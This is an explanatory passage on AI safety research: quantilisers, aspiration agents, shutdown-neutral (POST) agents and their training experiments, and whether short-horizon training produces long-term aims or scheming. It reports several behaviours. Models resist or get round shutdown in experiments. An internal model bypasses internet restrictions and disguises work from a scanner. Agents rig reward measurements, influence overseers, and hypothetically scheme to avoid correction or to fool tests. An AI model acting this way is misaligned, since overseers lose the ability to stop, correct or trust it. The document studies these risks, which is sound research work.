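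The remedy is to let the reward depend on history. After each day, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's own discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works as it planned to. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective.

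The agent now sticks to its plan, but its first day's preferences decide everything it does afterwards. Pitis doesn't think a generation should have to carry out its ancestors' wishes for ever. If the agent instead averages over all the days, so that none has priority, it works every day and misses a day of play that would have hurt nobody. As a compromise, Pitis lets the influence of old preferences fade gradually. In one calculation, the agent's tastes shift over ten steps towards an occasional day of play. With a slow fade, it plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays every tenth step. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 if those preferences had decided the whole future.

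Designers can use these results to build a consistent long-term objective for several people. Doing so doesn't reduce the potential gain from tampering, since the agent still maximises a sum that every later state can affect. If the channel that delivers both Alice's and Bob's rewards has been tampered with, remembering how to weigh those rewards doesn't help.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

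In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an agent that ranks actions as a maximiser does but doesn't always choose the top one. It starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as those a competent person might take in the situation. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution and chooses from it at random, in proportion to each action's original probability.

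Suppose that of 1,000 farmers holding the seed, 499 would eat it, 500 would plant it and one would rig the scales. At γ = 0.9, eating scores 3, planting 9 and rigging 18. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the 100 highest-scoring farmers, of whom 99 would plant the seed and one would rig the scales.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of rigging | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the farmers) | 0.1% | 6.0 |
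| 0.1 | 1% | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 18 |

Keeping a tenth of the farmers gets the agent nearly everything that honest planting offers, at a 1% risk of fraud.

Discarding all but a fraction q of the trusted distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any kind of harm that can't be negative, the agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. At q = 0.1, an agent modelled on farmers who do £20 of damage on average does at most £200 on average. This limit holds even if the designers don't know what the damage consists of, whereas a rule against touching the scales left them needing to think of wet sacks as well. No other way of choosing gets a higher average score without making some action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.

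A quantiliser can still take account of long-term effects, because it can rank actions by ordinary action values. Rigging also stays at the top of its ranking, and only the rarity of dishonest farmers limits how often the agent does it. The guarantee therefore gives little protection if the trusted distribution is bad. Suppose that distribution comes from an imitator that matches a wise adviser 99.9% of the time and does something terrible otherwise. At q = 0.001, the quantiliser might do the terrible thing every time if it scored well.

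The guarantee also weakens quickly when the agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual moves, and a person would make each of them one time in ten. She would make all ten about once in ten billion attempts. But if each move scores best at its step, an agent that always chooses from the top-scoring tenth of actions makes all ten moves every time.

Designers can avoid this by having the agent rank complete plans instead of single moves. The chance of the disaster then rises to at most one in a billion, but the same limit applies to a brilliant plan made of ten unusual moves. If a strong Go player would find a winning move once in ten thousand games, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 plays it at most once in a thousand. Because the bound limits any action that people rarely take, good or bad, quantilising suits work where people are already good and designers want a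 modest improvement. It is poorly suited to finding strategies nobody would think of.

### Aiming at a target

An agent can also take the first action it finds whose value reaches a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. If the threshold in the seed problem is 9, planting is good enough. But rigging the scales also reaches 9, and the threshold gives the agent no reason to reject it.

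Designers can easily turn a satisficer back into a maximiser by accident. Suppose they tell the agent to make it as likely as possible that the harvest reaches 10. There may always be another precaution it can take against hail, thieves or being switched off, so it will keep taking precautions long after a sensible farmer would have stopped.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on agents that avoid this by treating the target, called an aspiration, as a value to meet in expectation, so exceeding it is no better than falling short. An agent with an aspiration of 6 could eat the seed half the time, for 3, and plant it half the time, for 9. The agent adjusts its target for each new decision. If it aims at 9 and plants the seed, it aims at 10 once it reaches state B, where the harvest is one step nearer.

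The same agent could also reach 6 by eating the seed 80% of the time and rigging the scales the other 20%. There are usually many ways to meet an aspiration, so designers can add further criteria, for example that the agent should prefer whichever way disturbs its surroundings least. This freedom is the method's appeal, since a maximiser can choose a gentler action only when that action ties for first place. The main objection is that the agent's safety then depends mostly on the further criteria, which designers still have to write.

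How much the agent gains from tampering depends on its target. Suppose again that an overseer may switch it off after planting, with a probability of one half, which makes planting worth 4.5. An agent with a target of 4 can plant two thirds of the time and eat the rest of the time, so it has no need to jam the switch. With a target of 9, neither eating nor planting is enough while the switch works, and jamming it starts to look necessary. Designers therefore need a fair idea of what the agent can achieve without tampering before they set the target, and they may not have one for a task that nobody has done before.

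### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Quantilisers and aspiration-based agents hold back from maximising. Elliott Thornley's proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) lets the agent pursue its goals as hard as it likes and removes only its interest in how long it runs. Thornley considers the agent's possible trajectories, each of which runs from its first step to its shutdown. He wants the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which he abbreviates to POST. For example, the agent may prefer a ten-step trajectory with a good harvest to a ten-step trajectory with a bad one, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any eleven-step trajectory.

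Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it reliably chooses that option, and it lacks a preference if it chooses at random. An agent can lack a preference between two options without considering them equally good. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single scale of value fits all three choices. Thornley needs preferences of this kind because of theorems about agents that rank everything on one scale. Such an agent is neutral about shutdown only when a short life and a long one are exactly equally good, and the slightest improvement to either makes the agent prefer it.

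An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would still be dangerous. Thornley expects capable agents to face a different sort of choice, because they can never be certain when somebody will switch them off. Whatever they do, there is some probability of shutdown at each possible time. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it, using effort that could have made another paperclip.

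| | Paperclips if shut down after step 1 | Paperclips if shut down after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

A maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because it compares the options separately for each length of life and finds that allowing shutdown is better for both lengths. Resisting would only make the longer life more likely, and the agent won't give anything up for that. Thornley compares it to a customer who lets a wheel pick her ice cream because she has no preference among the flavours, and so has no reason to pay the owner to bias the wheel. He calls this property neutrality and proves that it follows from POST and some conditions that he expects any competent agent to meet.

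Long-term effects still guide the agent. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Comparing the options length by length doesn't settle the choice, because the first is better if the agent is shut down early and the second is better if it keeps running. Thornley therefore adds a rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent sums the utility it would get at each length without weighting by how likely that length is. Taking the $1 gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like someone who plans carefully for the future but is certain that nothing she does can change when she will die. Holtman's agent, which plans as if its stop button did nothing, behaves similarly, but Thornley's agent doesn't have to believe anything false.

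In the seed problem, a neutral agent would not give up anything to jam its off switch. It would still have an incentive to rig the scales, because that doubles the registered harvest in every life long enough to include a harvest. Neutrality removes the incentive to control the time of shutdown but leaves the agent's other incentives unchanged. Thornley accepts this, since he offers neutrality as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

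Even for shutdown, neutrality doesn't cover every case. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. The problem is harder if surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it is powerful, and so likely to make ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. The sum for resisting is then 0 + 10, against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown, and the agent may resist. But surviving a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so Thornley expects the agent to resist feebly, which would hardly change its chance of surviving.

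The agent might also build other agents that aren't neutral. Thornley argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making a capable non-neutral agent would take separate training, which people could watch for. Replying to a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later post on the proposal, the proposal's defenders concede that POST alone doesn't rule out building non-neutral agents. They add that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to keep such a project secret if secrecy served only to delay its own shutdown.

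### Training a model to be neutral

Ordinary training teaches an agent to pick one best action, so it has to change if the agent is to choose lengths at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developed a reward for this purpose and used it to train simple agents in small grid worlds. The agent plays the same game many times without remembering its earlier attempts. When it collects a coin worth c, it receives

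λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent on its third attempt that has chosen the longer length twice gets 0.9 times c/m if it chooses that length again, and about 1.11 times c/m if it switches. The agent gets more reward for varying its choices, but it can't remember what it chose before, so the best it can do is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can at that length.

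In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the method on neural networks. Their agents collected coins in grids where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Neutrality ranged from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length, to 1, for an even split between lengths. Usefulness was the share of the available coins that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. On 200 grids not used in training, ordinarily trained agents had a neutrality of 0 and a usefulness of 0.67 or 0.64, depending on the training algorithm. With the new reward, neutrality was about 0.75 and usefulness was 0.74 for both algorithms. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing lengths at random kept the other agents from memorising those grids.

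They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. In 436 of 1,000 test questions, it delayed shutdown and took the larger coin. In the other 564, it accepted the shorter game and took the smaller coin. In a separate test, where the model could gain reward by influencing a human overseer, an ordinarily trained version did so 91% of the time and the neutral version 47%. That is a large drop, but one would expect about the same rate from a model that had only learned to choose at random.

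The later experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents* address this doubt. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, only on choices between outcomes that were certain, then tested them on uncertain ones. In these tests, a model could accept a lower score at each length to make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
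|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Choosing at random would have moved both averages towards 0.5, but Llama's moved away from it. In further tests, Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved the score at each length, as it should under the theory. Llama became reluctant to do so even then, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown rather than to be neutral about it.

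So training on one kind of choice carried over to another, as Thornley's argument from POST to neutrality predicts. But the theory describes an agent that never gives anything up to avoid shutdown, and a probability of 0.30 is well above zero. The models also only answered multiple-choice questions about invented scores. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way would stay neutral while working for hours on a real computer, and Cullen and colleagues list such environments as future work. They acknowledge that instilling neutrality reliably might be as hard as aligning the agent, but they hope it will be easier because neutrality is simple and trainers can easily see how long a run lasted.

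### What neutrality costs

Thorstad thinks a neutral agent gives up too much reward. In the grid worlds, a longer game often lets the agent collect more coins, but a neutral agent chooses it only half the time. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers a thousand. An ordinary agent collects a thousand, while a neutral agent averages about 500. Both count as perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure, because each collects everything available at the length it chose. Thorstad points out that designers can make the loss as large as they like by adding coins to the long game. With two lengths, the agent averages at least half of the most it could have collected, but with ten equally likely lengths it might average only a tenth.

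He compares the agent to a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he'd rather have kept the money. The argument fails because paying affects whether he goes to jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character wants $10 to protect your car, and replies that it differs from his agent's case in one respect. You would rather pay and keep your windscreen than keep the $10 and lose the windscreen, whereas his agent has no preference between a longer life that requires giving something up and a shorter one that doesn't.

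That reply shows that the agent isn't inconsistent, but the agent still misses out on the coins. Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and say they chose it because an agent that reliably picked the longer game might resist shutdown. Thornley's better answer is that in real choices every length has some probability whatever the agent chooses, so a neutral agent wouldn't decide at random how long to keep running. It would invest, plan and work normally. But it still wouldn't give up anything merely to keep itself running, and some jobs require that. For example, a farm robot that is neutral about every way of stopping has no reason of its own to get out of the way of a lorry.

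Whether such training is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared.

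Thorstad concludes that clear requests may achieve much of what neutrality is meant to achieve. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request, especially if it took the request as a sign that something was badly wrong. This would require far less than neutrality, but it relies on the agent caring about what people want, and Thornley designed his proposal for agents that don't. The experiments also used a harmless task, and the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. The results are some reason to try clear instructions first, but they are little evidence of what an agent would do if it had a great deal to lose by stopping.

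## Whether training on short-term objectives produces short-term aims

Developers who set the discount factor γ to 0, or who reward a model for varying the length of its games, choose which behaviour to reinforce, but they don't directly choose the trained agent's aims. An agent whose actions were never credited with later rewards might still have aims for next year, which would give it a motive to manipulate outcomes in its favour.

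The evidence on this is easy to misread because an AI system can have long-term effects, be good at long tasks, or have aims that reach into the future, and showing that it has one of these properties doesn't show that it has another. The same is true of people. A walker who drops a cigarette in a dry wood can change a valley for a century without meaning to. An actuary can forecast the pension bill for 2070 while caring only about Friday's pay. A woman who plants an oak for her grandchildren wants something to happen after she is dead.

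### What training pushes against

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines an episode as the period of calendar time in which an action's consequences can still change the training update that follows from it. If developers give a model five minutes for a mathematics problem and then score its answer, nothing that happens in the sixth minute can affect the update. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to care about the sixth minute, and it discourages any such concern that reduces the model's reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter to the world because it calculates that this will make a solution to the problem more likely within the next century. The model hands in no answer, so training makes it less likely to write such letters.

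A model can have aims that don't extend beyond the episode even if it has no concept of an episode. For example, it might aim to give an honest reply, regardless of what the reply leads to. This objective is over actions, so it needs no time limit to exclude later events.

Training doesn't remove a long-term goal that never reduces the model's reward. Suppose a model learns to collect gold coins in a game and doesn't know that other games exist. It will behave the same way whether it wants coins in this game or coins for ever. Developers can make the behaviour differ by offering the model a choice between 5 coins now and 1 coin now plus 20 in the next game. A model that wants coins for ever takes the 1 coin and scores badly, so training weakens the goal.

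Carlsmith finds this encouraging, but only for models that don't yet understand that they are in training. A model that does understand may take the 5 coins to avoid having its goal changed. The test would then reinforce that choice without changing the goal.

### How longer aims might arise anyway

If training favours simple goals, it may favour those without a deadline. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 collection of reasons why an AI might come to care about the distant future, points out that "maximise stamps indefinitely" is simpler than "maximise stamps up until 11:59 pm today". Carlsmith similarly thinks that goals don't have time limits by default. For example, someone who fails to solve a problem in an exam may still want to know the answer afterwards.

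He adds that a model may not measure time as people do. For example, it might learn to finish a job within 100 keystrokes, but a user can wait a week between two keystrokes. A limit that kept the model's goal within the episode during training might not do so after training.

Simplicity may favour a goal about outcomes with no deadline over the same goal with one, but that doesn't show that a model will have a goal about outcomes at all. "Answer honestly" isn't a goal about outcomes, yet it is as short as "maximise stamps" and doesn't mention a deadline either.

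Language models might also pick up long-term aims from the human writing they learn to predict, since people plan decades ahead. If a user asks a model to run a company as Elon Musk would, it might imitate his ambitions as well as his decisions. *Non-myopia stories* mentions jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, as a sign that models sometimes abandon their trained behaviour to continue a text more faithfully. Shortening the episodes in later training wouldn't remove what the model had already learned from human text.

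A model might instead start out with a jumble of habits and impulses and later try to work out what its goals really are. Carlsmith compares this to people who adopt very long-term goals after thinking hard about ethics. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because plenty of capable people never think that hard about ethics, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

Training could also produce long-term aims because they lead to scheming, and scheming scores well. Suppose a stamp-collecting AI wants only blue stamps, but its reward counts stamps of every colour. It passes up red stamps and scores badly. If it cared about getting blue stamps indefinitely, it might collect every colour during training to avoid being corrected. Its score would rise, so training could reinforce the long-term aim.

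Carlsmith doubts that training would find this solution easily. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes tiny changes to a model that raise the reward. Extending the blue-stamp collector's concern from one day to a day and a minute gives it no reason to scheme, so the change brings no extra reward. He asks whether a tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future. This seems unlikely, but Carlsmith doesn't rule out the equivalent in a model, because people have poor intuitions about what many small changes can add up to and have misjudged the evolution of the eye in the same way. It is easier to see how training could strengthen a long-term drive that the model already had among many others.

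### Approval that teaches the wrong lesson

Developers may also deliberately try to give a model long-term aims. Developers who want a model to maximise a company's profit over a year can't wait a year to score each attempt. Carlsmith expects they might instead reward steps that look likely to lead to profit, and hope the model comes to care about profit itself. Because the reward never depends on the actual profit, he describes this as trying to cause a kind of misgeneralisation on purpose.

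This complicates using far-sighted approval to keep an agent's aims short-term, because the training signal can be much the same. *Non-myopia stories* describes a programmer who scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. A model can score well by learning to forecast user numbers and choosing the features with the highest forecasts. It may end up aiming for more users, even though every training episode ended when the programmer gave her score.

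The seed problem shows why we may not be able to tell from the scores alone which aim an agent has learned. Suppose the farmer gives planting a 9, eating a 3, and rigging the scales or jamming the off switch a 0.

| What the agent wants | Eat or plant? | Plant, or rig the scales without planting? | Jam a switch that would stop the harvest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for its present action | plant | plant | no |
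| As much real grain as possible | plant | plant | yes |
| The highest reading on the scales | plant | rig | yes |

If training offers only the choice between eating and planting, all three agents get a 9. A chance to rig the scales exposes the agent that wants a high reading. To distinguish the agent that wants grain from the one that wants approval, training must include a case like the switch, where getting grain means losing approval. Even then, an agent that knows it is in training can leave the switch alone until later. MONA's experiments recorded what agents did, so they can't distinguish between these two aims.

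Carlsmith also argues that a judge who forecasts a plan's results may be able to tell that it will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm other people. Someone who saw the results would know. Training on the judge's scores therefore leaves more room for the wrong long-term goal than training on the results would. But if the judge is very good and hard to fool, a model that tries to make profits may score as well as one that studies the judge, or better, because it spends no effort studying her.

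Longer episodes move the boundary without removing it. If training counts everything that happens within a month, a model that wants reward has a motive to help seize control of its reward whenever doing so would increase that reward within the month. No training run can directly reward concern for distant galaxies trillions of years from now, because nobody could wait to see the result. Carlsmith still suspects that month-long episodes make unlimited aims somewhat more likely, because a model that has learned to think about next month has more of the habits a schemer would need. He says he finds part of this intuition hard to justify.

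### Learners that invest without planning to

Researchers have experimentally tested one way that training on short-term objectives could produce behaviour with long-term benefits, and it doesn't require the agent to think about the future. *Non-myopia stories* imagines 100 stamp collectors that learn from each day's stamps. Every 50 days, the developers overwrite the 50 worst collectors with copies of the 50 best. The daily training doesn't reward work that brings in stamps the next day, but the copying favours collectors that do such work because they have more stamps by the end of the 50 days.

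In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two very small problems to see when this happens. In each, a learner could do slightly worse now to make its next step easier. They call the incentive to do so hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it with enough training.

In the first problem, a program predicts two random numbers that each average 0. The penalty for a wrong guess is the square of the error, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Moving the first guess from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now but reduces the penalty at the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never raised the guess.

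The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the deliberately bad guess.

The second problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous step.

| | Cooperated last step | Defected last step |
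|---|---|---|
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |

Defecting always earns an agent 0.5 more now and 1 less at the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should defect, and agents trained by REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, nearly always did. This result supports the commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* who expected such methods to teach agents to press the button. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many agents cooperated. Cooperation became more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

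The outer loop's longer horizon, compared with the agent's own training, seems to explain only part of the cooperation. To test this explanation, the researchers used a different outer loop that added up the rewards of the last few steps, and agents cooperated only if the loop counted more than one step. But population-based training could produce cooperation even when it copied agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to get 0 while a habitual defector gets −0.5. The loop therefore selects the cooperator for a reward that came from its earlier choice.

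The same correlation caused problems even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They set γ to 0 and had the agents act at random a tenth of the time. In three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If an agent's last action was equally likely to have been cooperating or defecting, defecting earns 0 on average and cooperating earns −0.5. If instead each action matches the previous one with probability p, defecting averages 0.5 − p and cooperating averages p − 1, so cooperating looks better whenever p is above 0.75. This happens because the estimates credit each action with the effects of the previous one. The agent in the button problem reached a similar conclusion by reasoning about its predecessor, whereas a Q-learner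 reaches it by averaging the rewards it receives.

To prevent this, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, a method they call context swapping, so that the benefit of a learner's cooperation went to whichever learner arrived next. This reduced cooperation in the small problems to nearly the ordinary level, although with ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

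Context swapping didn't work well in the third experiment, which simulated a news recommender. As in the later recommender experiment on path-specific objectives, users became more interested in whatever they saw. They also used the service more or less depending on how much they liked the top article. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This larger change in interests occurred only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did.

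All three experiments measured behaviour with later effects rather than aims. The agents trained by REINFORCE in the prisoner's dilemma consisted of a single adjustable number that set how often they defected, so they could not represent a plan. An agent can therefore give up immediate reward in a way that increases later reward without aiming for that increase, and setting γ to 0 doesn't always prevent this behaviour.

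Real developers run something like an outer loop whenever they compare several trained models and keep the one they like best. *Non-myopia stories* describes this as weaker selection, since developers compare fewer models, and leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter. With MONA, this selection would matter most if developers chose between agents by their results at the end of the season.

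### Early tests on language models

Language models are harder to test, partly because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2022 Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment tried to find out whether models trained on human feedback would choose a worse token now to get a better reply overall. Ordinary pretraining scores each token separately, but human feedback scores the whole reply, so Murphy and Kinniment expected it to reward planning ahead.

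Researchers asked models to choose at random between two labelled replies, such as an abusive one labelled A and a friendly one labelled B. The letters are harmless, so the researchers thought a model would avoid A only if it anticipated the abuse that might follow. They used 1,088 such prompts and 1,122 control prompts in which both replies were abusive or both were friendly. Three of OpenAI's four InstructGPT models clearly favoured the letter of the friendly reply. The fourth didn't, and neither did the GPT-3 models from which OpenAI had made them.

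Murphy and Kinniment later realised that the result didn't show what they wanted, because the abusive reply was already in the prompt, next to the letter A. A model could avoid A because of that nearby text, without taking any later token into account. They also learned that OpenAI had trained most of these models to imitate highly rated replies, not with reinforcement learning as the two had assumed. They planned a second test comparing prompts where the model only had to name a letter with prompts where it would have to repeat the whole reply. If the model avoided A more strongly when it would have to repeat the abuse, that would be better evidence that it was taking later tokens into account.

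Readers of the post *Steering Behaviour* disagreed about what would count as a positive result. One argued that GPT-3 must look past the next token, because it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names an object. Given a description of a fierce orange animal from India, it preferred "a", as it should if it expected to write "tiger". Defenders of the experiment replied that such a model looks ahead only to get the next token right. By their definition, it would be non-myopic only if it accepted a worse prediction now to get a better one later. The "tiger" example therefore shows that GPT-3 can anticipate later words, but not what it aims for.

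Another reader doubted that short-sightedness within a sentence had much to do with short-sightedness over the periods in which AI systems act. Developers can make a model compare several sentences before it chooses one, and he found it hard to believe that this would make it noticeably more dangerous. He seems right, since a model can choose a polite sentence over a rude one without aiming to affect the next conversation. Murphy and Kinniment listed tests across several episodes among their ideas for later work, but said they would be very surprised if such tests found anything in versions of GPT-3.

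*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, which shares an author with the 2020 paper, suggests using that paper's prisoner's dilemma for that purpose, but explains why the results would be hard to interpret. The researchers designed the game to test learning methods, which get their goal from the reward. A finished language model needs the goal explained in a prompt, and its answer may depend on the wording. If the model cooperates, it may be imitating the sensible people in its training text.

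Researchers could instead train the model further on the game with γ = 0. If the model still cooperated, the post's author would treat that as fairly strong evidence that the system is dangerous. But a dangerous system might recognise the game, since the paper is probably in its training data, and defect as a harmless model would to avoid suspicion.

### Long-running models and reward-seeking in 2026

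In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued against the most worrying forecasts by pointing to the length of training tasks. He agreed that developers could, without meaning to, easily train a model to deceive them. But he didn't expect them to run reinforcement learning on year-long tasks, and guessed that the tasks might last "a week or a month at most". He argued that a model trained that way should learn to get whatever reward it can within that time, while wanting to take over the world would need much longer-term goals.

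Wiblin, the interviewer, presents this guess in his episode summary as a description of current practice, with "a week at most" as the limit. In the interview, Shah spoke for himself and said "maybe". He also granted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and said he knew of no argument that ruled this out. His claim is about what to expect by default, and rests on the same reasoning as Carlsmith's argument about the sixth minute.

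A month later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model that could work unsupervised for hours, days or weeks. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way round restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet. In another, it disguised part of its work so that an automatic scanner wouldn't block it. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it to a limited group with new safeguards, including a monitor that reviews all the model's actions together instead of judging each one separately.

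A model that runs for weeks need not have been trained on week-long episodes, and OpenAI doesn't say how long its training episodes were, so this is not clear evidence against Shah. The incidents show competence and persistence at long tasks. In both cases the model was pursuing a task it had been given, or its own reading of that task, and nothing in the account suggests that it cared what happened afterwards. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as they worked, and that training them to remember improved their behaviour. At least some of the problems therefore seem to have come from forgetting a restriction, which doesn't require a long-term aim. The incidents still support the worry that a capable system can do harm without aiming at anything beyond its current task.

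Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, came closer to measuring models' aims. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever scores its work. A model may not believe what it reads about its grader in a prompt, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each model on invented articles and papers. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded a certain programming style and that OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite, and they taught the other copy the reverse.

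They then measured how often each copy used the style. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about 0. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

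Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. A late version was also far more likely than an early one to decide whether to keep a promise based on which choice it believed the grader rewarded.

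This fits Shah's prediction that models learn to go after reward, but it doesn't show how far ahead they look. The researchers point out that a model might value the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, their later list of questions, describes the second kind as pleasing the overseers now "in order to accomplish some other thing later". A model that cares only about its current score and one that is scheming towards goals a century away could both have a gap of 86 points. Researchers might learn more about this by varying when the grader's reward arrives, as well as what it is for.

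### Working with a model that has short-term aims

If models do turn out to care mostly about quick rewards, developers will still need to get long-term work out of them. The chain of monthly forecasts that Redwood Research proposed in April 2026 is meant for this case. In the hypothetical example, the model forecasts the coming month very well, but its three-month forecasts are wrong even about intermediate events it should have foreseen. The same pattern in a real model would suggest that its aims covered a shorter period than its abilities did.

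The proposal is close to temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts each estimate towards the next one, but its designers mainly want to give a capable model a reason to try. They therefore hope that explaining the arrangement will help even before any training. That would work only if the model believes the promised rewards will come. Redwood Research reports no experiment testing the proposal.

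Small biases could also accumulate. Suppose a model's forecasts are too optimistic by 5 percentage points, and each one predicts the next, including its bias. Each forecast may then add another 5 points to one that is already too high, so the first in a chain of three would be 15 points too high. Training the model on its errors should reduce the bias, because each monthly forecast would miss the next one by a measurable amount.

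A more serious difficulty is that the distant future can still influence a model with a short-term aim. Suppose the developers ask for a forecast of whether AI systems will seize control, and the model expects that whoever is in charge at the end will give the last reward. The model then has an incentive to forecast whatever the new rulers would like to hear, and the chain carries this incentive back to the present, one month at a time. Redwood Research therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that will be settled well before any such takeover, but notes that a model might try to please future AI systems even on those questions. Ordinary training might remove this habit, since the habit would reduce the model's reward today, but only if training is strict enough to detect the difference.
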